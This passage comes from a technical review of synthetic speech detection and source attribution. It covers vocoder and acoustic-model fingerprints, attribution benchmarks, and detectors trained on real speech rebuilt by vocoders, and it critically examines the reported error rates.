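A set of decision trees combines the measurements, and the whole model takes up 151 KiB. Liu and Liu trained it on seven speech generators and two collections of human speech, then tested it on 86,234 other recordings from the same sources. Its EER was 0.021%, or about nine errors among the 43,117 human recordings and nine among the 43,117 synthetic ones. AASIST, at 1.14 MiB, reached the same EER.

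To see what happens with an unfamiliar generator, they retrained the model seven times, leaving out a different generator each time and testing on the one left out:

| Generator left out of training | EER |
|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 0.014% |
| Tortoise | 0.288% |
| Fish-Speech | 1.046% |
| ParlerTTS | 3.245% |
| StyleTTS2 | 3.845% |
| OpenVoice | 5.065% |
| MeloTTS | 6.747% |

The average error is 2.893%, more than a hundred times the error on familiar generators. OpenVoice has the second-highest error, even though Liu and Liu derive its 5,512.5 Hz tone from its strides. Evidently, a model trained on other decoders may not recognise a tone even when its likely frequency is known.

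With its threshold unchanged, the original small model also caught most clips from four newer text-to-speech systems: 99.5% for CosyVoice2, 90.0% for VibeVoice, 89.0% for Chatterbox and 82.5% for Qwen3-TTS. Four neural detectors trained on the same data caught between 94% and 100%, but they accepted only 71.8% to 90.7% of human recordings from an unfamiliar collection, compared with 98.4% for the small model. Some of their advantage in catching fakes may therefore come from a tendency to label unfamiliar audio synthetic.

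Liu and Liu propose the model as a first filter that passes suspicious clips to a much larger detector. They estimate that, if one recording in ten is synthetic, this would cut the energy used for detection by 84.4% while missing 0.05% of the fakes. They chose that operating point using the test data and familiar generators, so a real deployment would probably miss more fakes.

These scores don't show how much the tones contribute. Two of the four kinds of measurements describe speech in general and could reflect an unnatural rhythm or the sound of a particular recording studio. Liu and Liu report no test result for the peaks alone. Their human and synthetic clips also come from different collections, and they did not even out the loudness or trim silences. Converting the audio to 16,000 samples a second removed some of the marks they predict, including CosyVoice2's peak at 10 kHz.

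## Whether the vocoder can be identified, and whether it hides the rest of the system

Source attribution means identifying the system, or one component of the system, that produced a synthetic recording. It can help investigators trace whoever made a fake, and it can give companies evidence that someone misused their model. It also matters for detection, because a vocoder that is easy to identify is an easy shortcut for a detector, especially if the vocoder's marks hide those of the acoustic model.

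### Telling vocoders apart

In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) generated Mandarin speech with one acoustic model and eight vocoders, then trained classifiers to identify the vocoder. Two vocoders, STRAIGHT and Griffin-Lim, were older signal-processing methods, and the other six were neural networks, including WaveNet and HiFi-GAN. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test clips, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising voices.

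Attribution studies usually report an F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ averaged over the labels. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of clips given that label that belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of clips belonging to that label that are given it. The best classifier in this study scored 99.99 out of 100.

Yan and colleagues also compared three ways of describing the spectrum. With the same classifier, features on a linear frequency scale gave 99.99, features on the mel scale 98.35, and features with a variable resolution 96.68. A linear scale gives high frequencies as much detail as low ones, and the researchers saw larger differences between the vocoders at high frequencies. This is consistent with the fact that many vocoders have to fill in the highest frequencies.

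A score of 99.99 doesn't show what the classifier recognised. Each neural vocoder was a single trained network that produced both the training and the test clips, so the classifier may have learned to recognise HiFi-GAN in general, or only that one copy of it. It may also have used another cue, such as how the clips began. Yan and colleagues noticed that clips from LPCNet, one of the neural vocoders, began differently from the others, which were almost silent at the start. They also report that their method does not work well on unknown vocoders.

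### Copies of the same vocoder

Zhang and colleagues studied the effects of a vocoder's architecture and its weights separately. They trained 14 vocoders on the same English recordings, using four architectures (Parallel WaveGAN, HiFi-GAN, Multiband MelGAN and StyleMelGAN). Vocoders with the same architecture differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights, or in the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. They then resynthesised real recordings with these vocoders and trained a classifier to identify which vocoder, if any, had produced a recording.

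The classifier reached an F1 of 98.44 when it was trained and tested on the same single copy of each architecture. It labelled 3.8% of HiFi-GAN clips as real, compared with 0.4% or less for each of the other three architectures.

A second classifier had to tell apart four copies of Parallel WaveGAN that differed only in their seeds. It still scored 95.73, and recognised each copy at least 92% of the time. The copies had the same layers, strides and training data, so the differences it detected must come from the weights.

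In the third, harder test, the classifier learned from one copy of each architecture and then had to name the architecture of copies retrained with another seed or batch size. F1 fell to 91.20. The classifier did worst on Multiband MelGAN, labelling 81.6% of its clips correctly and mistaking most of the rest for Parallel WaveGAN or HiFi-GAN. But it labelled almost none of the retrained vocoders' clips as real. Each architecture therefore leaves a trace that survives retraining, and each trained copy adds a trace of its own.

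These classifiers received 20 numbers for each short frame of sound, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum. A narrow tone of the kind one can calculate from a vocoder's strides could at most raise one of those numbers slightly, so the classifiers probably did not detect such tones. Vocoders must therefore also differ in coarser ways, such as how they spread energy across the high frequencies.

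### Changing one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the acoustic model or the vocoder leaves the stronger trace. They added three acoustic models: Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and Grad-TTS, a diffusion model that refines noise into a mel spectrogram over many steps. They trained some classifiers to identify the acoustic model and others to identify the vocoder.

| What the classifier names | Clips in training | What changes in the test | F1 |
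|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model | All from one vocoder | Nothing | 99.79 |
| Acoustic model | Three vocoders, each with every acoustic model | Nothing | 98.99 |
| Acoustic model | All from one vocoder | The vocoder | 10.05 |
| Vocoder | All from one acoustic model | The acoustic model | 98.42 |

The last two rows show how well each component was recognized when the other changed. Recognition of the acoustic model collapsed when the vocoder changed from HiFi-GAN to Parallel WaveGAN or StyleMelGAN, but recognition of the vocoder barely fell when the acoustic model changed from Tacotron 2 to FastSpeech 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vocoder's marks overshadow those of the acoustic model.

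The second half of that result is solid. The vocoder's trace is clearly recognisable whichever of the two acoustic models comes before it. The first half needs a closer look, because 10.05 is a suspicious number. The classifier had four possible answers, the three acoustic models and "real". Suppose that there are 100 clips of each kind and that a classifier labels all 400 real. For the label "real", recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so

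$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.40$$

The other three labels score zero, and the average over the four is 0.10, or 10 on a scale of 100.

The confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gave each label to each kind of clip, confirms this. After the vocoder changed, the classifier labelled at least 99.8% of the clips from each acoustic model as real, so it almost never mistook one acoustic model for another, such as Tacotron 2 for FastSpeech 2.

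In training, every synthetic clip had passed through the same copy of HiFi-GAN, and no real clip had. The classifier evidently used the trace of that copy to decide whether a clip was synthetic. The F1 of 10.05 therefore doesn't measure how much of the acoustic model's trace was left. A classifier without the option "real" would have had to pick an acoustic model, and might have done better than chance. The result is still a striking failure of detection, because the classifier had been trained on speech from all three acoustic models, yet it labelled nearly all of their speech as real when the vocoder was new.

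The test with three vocoders is better evidence about the acoustic model. Each acoustic model was paired with each vocoder, so the classifier could not infer the acoustic model from the vocoder, yet F1 was still 98.99. The acoustic models must therefore leave detectable traces of their own. Some of these may be as simple as speaking rate, because the researchers padded short clips with zeros to a fixed length, and a model that produces faster speech would leave more padding at the end. The same three vocoders also produced the test clips, so the classifier could have learned each of the nine combinations separately, without learning anything about Tacotron 2 that would carry over to a fourth vocoder.

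### Four systems with a shared vocoder

Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake*, controlled more of the process by retraining four text-to-speech systems (FastPitch, VITS, Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS) on recordings of a single speaker. They saved each system at nine stages of training and added its official version, for a total of 40 sets of weights.

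Their classifier is deliberately simple. A self-supervised encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers averaged over time. The classifier then finds the 56 most similar clips in a reference collection and takes a vote among their known sources. The researchers tried two encoders, a large version of XLS-R and w2v-BERT 2.0. The scores below are for naming the system, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

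| Reference clips | Test clips | XLS-R | w2v-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system with its usual vocoder | The same | 0.976 | 0.983 |
| One vocoder for all except VITS | The same | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Each system with its usual vocoder | Vocoders swapped between systems | 0.634 | 0.551 |
| Original speaker | Systems adapted to a new speaker | 0.361 | 0.657 |

Sharing a vocoder lowered the classifier's score by only about 0.04. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' collapsed test, this test shows directly that a classifier can tell acoustic models apart without help from the vocoder. VITS kept its built-in vocoder, so it was probably the easiest to identify. But even if the classifier labelled VITS perfectly, the other three would still have averaged about 0.92.

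Swapping the vocoders only in the test clips reduced the classifier's performance far more. VITS could not be included in the swap. If its clips stayed in the test and were still easy to classify, the other three systems averaged only about 0.51 with XLS-R and 0.40 with w2v-BERT. All the swapped vocoders were copies of HiFi-GAN that came with different systems, so the classifier was confused even without a change of architecture.

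Pîrlogeanu and colleagues found no clear pattern in the classifier's mistakes, and it still identified many sources correctly. If it had relied only on the vocoder, it would have labelled Grad-TTS speech as Matcha-TTS whenever the speech came through Matcha-TTS's vocoder. The encoders' features probably combine traces of the acoustic model and the vocoder, so a new pairing resembles neither of the systems it comes from.

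The last row of the table makes it less likely that vocoders are special in this respect. The researchers adapted each system to a new speaker by briefly training it further on 500 recordings. With XLS-R, this hurt attribution more than swapping the vocoders did. The classifier misattributed 65% of the adapted Grad-TTS clips to Matcha-TTS. Adding reference clips from the nine earlier training stages did not help, because all of those clips had the original speaker's voice. When the reference collection included clips from the adapted systems, F1 was about 0.99.

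### How a trace can survive and still be useless

The two studies are compatible. The acoustic model leaves a trace, but if the vocoder does not vary in a classifier's training data, training does not require it to separate that trace from the vocoder's.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier relies on a single measurement, which is 0 for real speech. Acoustic models A, B and C add 1, 2 and 3 to it, and the vocoder used in training adds 10. The synthetic training clips then measure 11, 12 and 13, and the classifier sets its boundaries halfway between the groups, at 5.5, 11.5 and 12.5. With a different vocoder that adds only 2, the clips measure 3, 4 and 5. The three acoustic models are still as far apart as before, but all the clips fall below 5.5, so the classifier labels them all real.

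A shared vocoder adds the same amount to the reference clips and the test clips, so the boundaries still work. This matches the 0.94 in Pîrlogeanu and colleagues' study. If each system has its own vocoder in training, the boundaries depend on the sum of the vocoder's contribution and the rest of the system's, so swapping the vocoders makes the classifier assign the wrong labels. Training on two vocoders would teach the classifier where both sets of clips lie, but it could still fail on a third unless it found a measurement that vocoders don't affect.

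Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and the two contributions may not simply add up. The vocoder might also erase part of the acoustic model's trace, for example by smoothing small irregularities in the spectrogram. Neither study measures how often that happens.

### Fingerprints without a trained classifier

A neural classifier can find almost any difference between its training classes, so comparing it with a more constrained method is useful. In *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints*, Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compute a fingerprint for each system from its output, without training a network.

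They first average the logarithm of a clip's spectrum over time, which gives one value per frequency, $E_x$. They then filter the clip, average again and subtract, which leaves a residual $R = E_x - E_{f(x)}$. The filter is meant to keep most of the speech content so that subtraction removes it. The average residual over many clips is the system's fingerprint $F$. To test a new clip, they calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the fingerprint:

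$$d = \sqrt{(R - F)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (R - F)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the residuals of the system's own clips vary. If they typically vary by 0.1 at one frequency and, independently, by 1 at another, a deviation of 0.3 counts as 3 at the first and 0.3 at the second. Fewer than 100 clips are enough for a reliable fingerprint.

The researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random clip from the target system lies closer to the fingerprint than a random clip from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 1.00 on a collection of mostly GAN vocoders' output. On ASVspoof 2019, it averaged between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of six target systems.

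One exception involves A02 and A03, two ASVspoof text-to-speech systems that share a signal-processing vocoder called WORLD and the same kind of acoustic features. Comparing A02's clips with A03's fingerprint gave an AUROC of only about 0.8, while A02's fingerprint separated the two systems perfectly. This could happen if A03's clips vary more, so that A02's fall within their normal range. The shared vocoder made the two systems more alike but still distinguishable.

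Pizarro and colleagues got a similar result with neural codecs. They had more trouble separating some codecs that turn audio into tokens the same way, with AUROC values as low as 0.75. They attribute this difficulty to shared components.

### Whether architecture alone determines the trace

A vocoder's layout determines where its upsampling tones can appear, and Afchar and colleagues found that a music codec's tones stayed in place after retraining. A trace might therefore depend on the architecture alone, which would let an investigator recognise every copy of HiFi-GAN, no matter who trained it.

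Zhang and colleagues' classifier could tell apart four copies of Parallel WaveGAN trained with different random seeds, which is evidence that architecture isn't all that matters. Architecture still seems to account for much of the trace, since the classifier named it correctly about nine times in ten for retrained copies. These findings don't conflict with the music result, which concerns only the positions of the tones.

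Pîrlogeanu and colleagues also found that each system's output is recognisable before any training. They generated noise with three random initialisations of each of the four systems. The classifier identified the system perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00, and could usually tell which of the three initialisations had produced a clip.

That early trace did not help identify trained systems. When the researchers used clips from untrained systems as the reference collection and tested clips from trained ones, F1 was 0.10 with both encoders, which is again the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that an architecture's mark can be read from an untrained network and used to identify trained ones. The test could have missed a trace that survives training, because the encoders learned from speech and all trained systems may look alike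 compared with noise.

Among the trained systems, identifying the set of weights was much harder than identifying the system. F1 was 0.52 with XLS-R and 0.45 with w2v-BERT, although random guessing among the 40 sets would give about 0.025. The training stages of VITS were the easiest to tell apart. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues think this may be because its built-in vocoder keeps changing during training, while the other three systems use a finished vocoder throughout.

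Image generators, which also end in a decoder, show similarly mixed results. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, found that a model trained from scratch on the architecture of Stable Diffusion XL had a quite different fingerprint from the original. When they decoded the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder of version 2.1, their method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1, which looks like an extreme form of the vocoder result. But when they passed images from three newer families of generators through another family's encoder and decoder, the attribution mostly stayed the same. How much a decoder hides probably depends on the system in front of it.

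Chen and colleagues tested speech on only one dataset. They separated unknown systems from known ones with an AUROC of 0.83, using groups of 16 clips. They did not swap speech decoders.

### How stable the trace is

A trace helps little with attribution if it changes with every sentence. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, tested whether traces persist using ten generators, including two vocoders, two voice-conversion systems and recent text-to-speech systems such as CosyVoice2 and Qwen3-TTS. Their best classifier identified the generator correctly for 99.7% of clips from familiar speakers, 91.8% from new speakers reading new texts, and 85.7% from a different collection of recordings, compared with 10% for random guessing.

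Many of these systems make random choices when they generate speech, so the same text can come out differently each time. The researchers regenerated correctly attributed clips with different seeds and found almost no change in accuracy, with the largest drop being 6%, for XTTS-v2. These seeds affect only the generation of a clip, while those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment affected the vocoder's weights.

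The trace was much less stable when Li and colleagues altered the finished audio. Reducing the audio to 10 bits per sample, with a little random noise to mask the rounding, lowered the best classifier's accuracy by 48.2% and another's by 29.9%. The paper's abstract gives the 48.2% figure for a single generator, but the detailed results give it for all ten. Most of the 20 listeners judged the reduction to 10 bits imperceptible. The only alteration they consistently heard was the strongest smoothing of the spectrum.

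The noise from this reduction is about 60 dB below the loudest level the file can hold, or roughly a thousandth of its amplitude. The classifiers must therefore have relied on very faint details, perhaps in silences or at high frequencies, where little other sound would mask the noise. The effect also varied widely between generators.

Li and colleagues conclude that the marks people can't hear are the more reliable basis for attribution. They argue mainly that asking two of the systems for happy, sad or angry speech barely changed the results. This was true of CosyVoice2, but the classifiers' accuracy on HiggsAudioV3 fell by 18.5% for angry speech in the second collection of recordings. Also, a mark that vanishes after an inaudible change to the file is reliable only as long as nobody processes the file. The emotion test does support the view that the classifiers rely little on how a sentence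 is spoken, as one would expect if they mainly recognise the final stage of synthesis.

The trace can remain even when attribution fails. When Pizarro and colleagues compressed their clips as MP3 files at 128 kbit/s, an ordinary setting, the AUROC on the collection of GAN vocoders fell from 1.00 to 0.63. It returned to 0.99 after they recalculated the fingerprints from compressed clips. Reverberation had a similar effect, with the AUROC falling to 0.65 and recovering to 0.97. The systems were still distinguishable, but their marks no longer matched the old fingerprints. The made-up example had the same problem, caused by a new vocoder instead of compression.

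Some vocoder traces also survive much louder noise than Li and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues added white noise only 10 dB below the speech, and their classifier still identified the vocoder with an F1 of 98.17. Reverberation lowered the F1 to between 83 and 86, and a 10% change in speed lowered it to about 90. Their classifier distinguished only four vocoders and real speech, and it used coarse features, which may explain the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Changing the speed would have shifted a fixed set of narrow tones, so the modest drop in F1 is another sign that the classifier used broader features.

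None of these tests includes an attacker who knows the method. When Pizarro and colleagues gave an attacker the fingerprints and let it adjust each clip step by step, the altered clips passed as the output of a different system chosen as the target in 97% of cases on ASVspoof 2019 and in all cases on a set of codec-generated speech.

### Attributing the acoustic model whatever the vocoder

Anyone with an acoustic model that produces mel spectrograms can pair it with a different vocoder. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Traceable TTS* that attribution should lead back to the acoustic model, which they changed to make this easier.

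Zhao and colleagues trained a generator and a discriminator toward a shared goal instead of against each other, as is usual. They trained the generator, F5-TTS, which turns noise into a mel spectrogram, to produce speech that the discriminator would recognise. In each of ten rounds, they also trained the discriminator to reject both real recordings and speech from the original F5-TTS. The vocoder stayed fixed, so its trace could not help to distinguish the modified model's speech from the original's.

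They then tested whether the partner network could distinguish F5-TTS from a mixture of real speech and three other text-to-speech systems. Its equal error rate was 11.50%, compared with 18.99% for a network trained separately on real speech and the unmodified F5-TTS. Automatic measures of speech quality did not get worse. Part of the gain may come from the extra examples the partner network learned to reject, because the separate network was not trained on them.

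Zhao and colleagues say that their method remains effective when the vocoder is replaced, but they report no experiment that tests this. The last phase of their training also gives a reason to doubt it. After the ten rounds, they dropped the original F5-TTS from the training data and continued with only modified F5-TTS and real recordings. All the clips that the network had to accept were then made with one vocoder, Vocos, while the real recordings that it had to reject involved no vocoder, so the network could again separate the two by detecting the vocoder.

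Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes*, try to separate the factors inside the classifier. They define a source as a combination of its architecture, its training data and any other specifics of its training, such as the seed. Their network summarises each clip in 128 numbers, with 48 for the architecture, 48 for the training data and 32 for everything else. During the network's training, clips from systems with the same architecture must have similar values in the 48 architecture numbers, even if the systems learned from different recordings.

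This is meant to let the network recognise new combinations of familiar parts. In the test, it received five example clips from each of 64 sources, 43 of which had not appeared in training, and had to match other clips to the correct source. Its F1 was 84.5, compared with 80.1 for a standard method. Sources with new architectures were still harder to recognise than those with new training data.

This approach could in principle separate the acoustic model from the vocoder, but Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues did not try that. They use "architecture" to mean the whole system, including the vocoder. If an acoustic model always appears with HiFi-GAN in the data, the 48 numbers that represent architecture could describe only HiFi-GAN.

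*Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) treats the vocoder as a separate attribute. It matches a clip to written descriptions of systems, so a new system can be added by describing it. One way to identify the vocoder is to find the best description of the whole system and look up the vocoder there. The other is to compare the clip with sentences that each name one vocoder. The first method can give the right answer without detecting any trace of the vocoder, because recognising the system is enough. The second has the same weakness if each system in the training data has only one vocoder.

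To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need data in which the components vary independently. *STOPA* (2025) is a dataset made for this purpose, with 13 synthesis systems assembled from eight acoustic models and six vocoders. *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing* (2025) notes that every clip has a label for each component. The systems cover only about a quarter of the 48 possible pairs, but some components appear in more than one system.

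The first results on this dataset were poor, with error rates above 30% for AASIST and another common network. The test includes systems that were absent from training. The classifier is given example clips of some of these, but not of others. The error rates are for recognising whole systems, so they don't show whether the acoustic model or the vocoder was harder to recognise. The vocoder may not always be the easier part. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues cite earlier work in which identifying the vocoder was especially difficult, in contrast to the near-perfect scores on small sets of familiar vocoders.

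## Training detectors on real speech rebuilt by vocoders

Some researchers deliberately use vocoder traces to train detectors. Their synthetic examples are real speech rebuilt by a vocoder, instead of clips from complete text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems. This can save a lot of work, since more than ten organisations spent six months producing the clips for ASVspoof 2019.

### How to make the data

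The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a real recording and label it "real".
2. Compute its mel spectrogram and, for some vocoders, its pitch over time.
3. Have several vocoders each rebuild the recording from these features.
4. Label the rebuilt versions "synthetic", and train the detector on both kinds of clip.

Rebuilding real speech with a vocoder requires no transcript and no model of the speaker's voice. The rebuilt clip keeps the original's words, voice and rhythm, and almost exactly its length. The silences also stay where they were, so a detector can't use their length to distinguish rebuilt clips from real ones.

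If the researcher otherwise treats the original recording and its vocoded copy alike, the two differ only by the vocoder's error, $\epsilon_v$. The method therefore makes "synthetic" and "vocoded" the same label by design, and relies on vocoders leaving a similar enough trace in generated speech.

### Four versions of a training set

Wang and Yamagishi (2023), in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created*, tested training detectors on vocoded speech using the 2,580 real clips from 20 speakers in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. They rebuilt each clip with four vocoders, producing 10,320 synthetic clips. The standard training set has the same real clips and 22,800 synthetic ones from text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems.

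They made four versions of the rebuilt set:

- **v1** used ready-made vocoders that work at 24,000 samples a second and had learned from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings.
- **v2** used the researchers' own vocoders, which also learned from LibriTTS but work at 16,000 samples a second, like the ASVspoof recordings.
- **v3** used the same designs as v2, trained from scratch on the ASVspoof real clips.
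- **v4** used the v2 vocoders after further training on the ASVspoof real clips.

The vocoders in v1 were HiFi-GAN and three other GAN vocoders. The other versions used HiFi-GAN, WaveGlow and two vocoders that combine a neural network with a signal-processing model of the voice. The detector was a self-supervised encoder with a small classifier. These are its EERs, averaged over three training runs:

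| Test set | Standard | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.98% | 5.78% | 5.32% | 8.74% | 4.36% |
| ASVspoof 2019, silence trimmed | 15.56% | 23.29% | 16.16% | 14.99% | 9.52% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 7.53% | 26.30% | 17.98% | 19.29% | 24.39% |
| WaveFake | 15.76% | 39.27% | 34.05% | 17.10% | 10.89% |
| In-the-Wild | 26.65% | 41.06% | 36.46% | 22.26% | 19.45% |
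| Eight test sets pooled | 14.24% | 36.57% | 39.95% | 19.39% | 16.35% |

Version 4 beat the standard set on trimmed clips and on In-the-Wild, but lost on untrimmed clips and on the pooled score. The standard set's lead on untrimmed clips probably comes largely from silence. It also had a large lead on calls, but on a trimmed set of calls its EER was 28.80%, against 21.43% for version 4.

The pooled score is hard to interpret because it uses one threshold for all eight test sets. It also gets worse if a detector's scores are generally higher on one set than on another. This is how v2 could have a pooled EER of 39.95% despite a lower EER on each test set. WaveFake also consists of rebuilt real speech, so a low error there is not evidence that a detector can recognise generated speech.

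### Sampling rate and tuning

The ASVspoof recordings contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. Converting them to 24,000 samples a second for v1 left the range from 8,000 to 12,000 Hz empty. The vocoders had not been trained on such recordings, so they may have made unusual errors, including some below 8,000 Hz that would remain after the conversion back to 16,000 samples a second. A detector could learn to recognise these errors, but a fraudster's text-to-speech system would not make them.

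Because v1 and v2 contain different vocoders, Wang and Yamagishi also compared subsets made only with HiFi-GAN. The detector trained on the 24,000 Hz version had an EER of 35.42% on ASVspoof 2019 and a pooled EER of 42.16%, compared with 18.76% and 36.99% for the one trained on the 16,000 Hz version. The 24,000 Hz version did better on In-the-Wild, but both detectors were close to guessing there. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the two copies of HiFi-GAN came from different software toolkits. Vocoder variety also seems to matter. Training on all four v2 vocoders gave an EER of 5.32% on ASVspoof 2019, though with four times as many synthetic clips.

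Tuning the vocoders to the target recordings, which is how v4 differs from v2, almost halved the EER on In-the-Wild. A vocoder trained only on audiobooks may reproduce other microphones and background noise badly, and the detector can then learn this mismatch instead of artifacts that other synthesis systems share. Tuning did not help on the calls, where v2 did better than v4.

The method also depended heavily on the self-supervised encoder. When Wang and Yamagishi trained AASIST, which has no such encoder, on v4, its EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 39.79%, compared with 1.54% after standard training. Its training loss had fallen to zero, so it had learned to separate the rebuilt clips from the originals. Yet its EER was 42.46% on the standard training set, which contains the same real clips it had trained on. What AASIST learned from the traces of these four vocoders hardly transferred to generated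 speech. The detector with the encoder had an EER of 1.47% in the same test.

### Learning from aligned pairs

Another advantage of rebuilt speech is that each synthetic clip lines up in time with its original. Wang and Yamagishi use this alignment in a contrastive feature loss, an extra training objective that makes the encoder's features more similar for clips with the same label and less similar for clips with different labels.

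Let $x_n$ and $z_n$ be the features of two clips at moment $n$. The similarity of the clips is

$$f(x,z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{x_n \cdot z_n}{\tau\,\lVert x_n\rVert\,\lVert z_n\rVert}$$

which is the average cosine of the angle between the features, divided by a constant $\tau = 0.07$. Each training batch contains one real clip $x$, its four rebuilt versions, and a copy of each of these five clips with added noise and distortion. With $x'$ for the distorted copy of the real clip and $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_8$ for the rebuilt clips and their copies, the loss for $x$ is

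$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x,x')}}{e^{f(x,x')} + \sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{f(x,\tilde{x}_j)}}$$

Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.9 between the two real versions and 0.8 between $x$ and each rebuilt clip. The loss is then about 1.07. If training lowers the 0.8 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.03. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to ignore the distortion and respond to the vocoder, because every clip in the batch has the same words at the same moments and separating speakers or sounds doesn't help.

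| Training method | ASVspoof 2019, trimmed | In-the-Wild | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 9.52% | 19.45% | 16.35% |
| v4, with distorted clips | 6.09% | 12.08% | 13.13% |
| v4, with distorted clips and contrastive loss, unmatched | 4.48% | 9.37% | 13.15% |
| v4, with distorted clips and contrastive loss, matched | 3.79% | 7.55% | 11.27% |
| Standard set, with distorted clips and contrastive loss | 9.00% | 17.07% | 13.68% |

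Much of the improvement on In-the-Wild came from the distorted clips, which are useful with any training set. The loss and the matching lowered the error further. But on the untrimmed calls, the matched version had an EER of 17.90%, against 3.30% for the standard set with the same loss. Adding compressed and frequency-filtered copies to each batch lowered the matched version's EER on these calls to 9.07% and gave the best pooled score, 9.33%, but raised the error on In-the-Wild to 10.21%.

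### More than 9,000 hours

Because the vocoders took less than a week to build, Wang and Yamagishi (2024) could make a much larger dataset for *Can Large-Scale Vocoded Spoofed Data Improve Speech Spoofing Countermeasure*. They rebuilt VoxCeleb2, which contains 2,360 hours of speech from 5,994 speakers, with four tuned vocoders, producing 9,440 hours of synthetic speech.

They first used it without labels to continue the encoder's self-supervised training, which took six days on four graphics cards. They then trained the whole detector on the small v4 set as before. The pooled EER fell from 11.13% with the original encoder to 10.54% with the updated one. Giving the classifier the difference between the two encoders' features lowered the EER to 9.07%. They also trained a single encoder to imitate that difference, which halved the model's size and gave an EER of 9.98%.

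The classifier that used two encoders had an EER of 4.07% on In-the-Wild, compared with 6.78% for the original. But a control that paired the original encoder with one trained only on real English speech reached 4.25%, so most of the improvement may have come from using two encoders. The control's pooled score was much worse, at 12.95%, because its scores shifted between test sets.

Training the detector directly on the labelled VoxCeleb2 data gave uneven results. For the detector with the single combined encoder, the EER on trimmed calls fell from 14.97% to 9.53%, perhaps because VoxCeleb2 contains similarly compressed audio, but the EER on WaveFake rose from 1.30% to 24.17%. Having many more speakers is therefore not enough to make the vocoder trace transfer reliably. Each training round used only a sample of the dataset, so these results don't show what training on all 9,440 hours would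 do.

### Naming the vocoder as a second task

Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, trained the detector with labels showing which vocoder had made each synthetic clip. Their dataset, LibriSeVoc, contains 13,201 real clips from LibriTTS (about 35 hours). Six vocoders rebuilt every clip, giving 79,206 synthetic clips (about 209 hours). WaveNet and WaveRNN generate one audio sample at a time, WaveGrad and DiffWave gradually refine noise, and MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN are GANs.

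The detector, RawNet2, has one feature extractor and two classifiers. One classifier decides whether a clip is real and the other names the vocoder. Training minimises

$$\lambda L_b + (1-\lambda)L_m$$

where $L_b$ is the loss for real or synthetic, $L_m$ the loss for the vocoder's identity, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The second task pushes the shared extractor to keep information about vocoders.

On LibriSeVoc, the detector's EER was 0.13%, compared with 0.17% for ordinary RawNet2, which left little room for improvement. On ASVspoof 2019, which includes generated speech, the EER fell from 6.10% to 4.54%. But the detector had trained on ASVspoof's own synthetic clips, so this result doesn't show that training on rebuilt speech alone would have been enough to detect generated speech.

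*Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, shows a larger benefit. On a smaller dataset, the second task lowered the EER from 2.69% to 1.41%. Every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.9 helped, but the gains didn't change steadily with the weight, so 0.5 may have done best partly by chance. In that dataset, a quarter of the speakers had only real clips and another quarter had only synthetic ones, which left some link between voice and label. LibriSeVoc removes that link by rebuilding every clip.

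The benefit disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained on LibriSeVoc and tested on WaveFake. The EER was 26.95% with the second task and 25.98% without it. Even for Parallel WaveGAN, which was in the training data, the EER was 35.53%. WaveFake uses other recordings and other trained copies of the vocoders, so training on an architecture was evidently not enough to detect it reliably there. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) nevertheless credits vocoder-aware systems with better generalisation, and cites this work.

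### Codecs and larger mixtures

The newer version of the method rebuilds speech with neural codecs, to prepare detectors for text-to-speech systems that end in a codec decoder. For *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) passed 42,965 training clips from VCTK, a collection of English studio recordings, through 31 codec models. They tested detectors on speech from 17 codec-based generation systems, taking most of it from the systems' demonstration pages.

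Training a detector on ASVspoof 2019 gave an equal error rate (EER) of 18.92%, and only six of the 31 codec models produced better training data. Training on samples from all 31 together gave 50%, no better than guessing. Balancing the data between decoders that upsample to a waveform and decoders that predict a spectrum gave 11.91%. Using four times as much balanced data and adding ASVspoof 5 lowered the EER to 8.07%, compared with 21.81% for ASVspoof 5 alone. These averages are uncertain because 576 of the 931 synthetic test clips come from a single system, MaskGCT.

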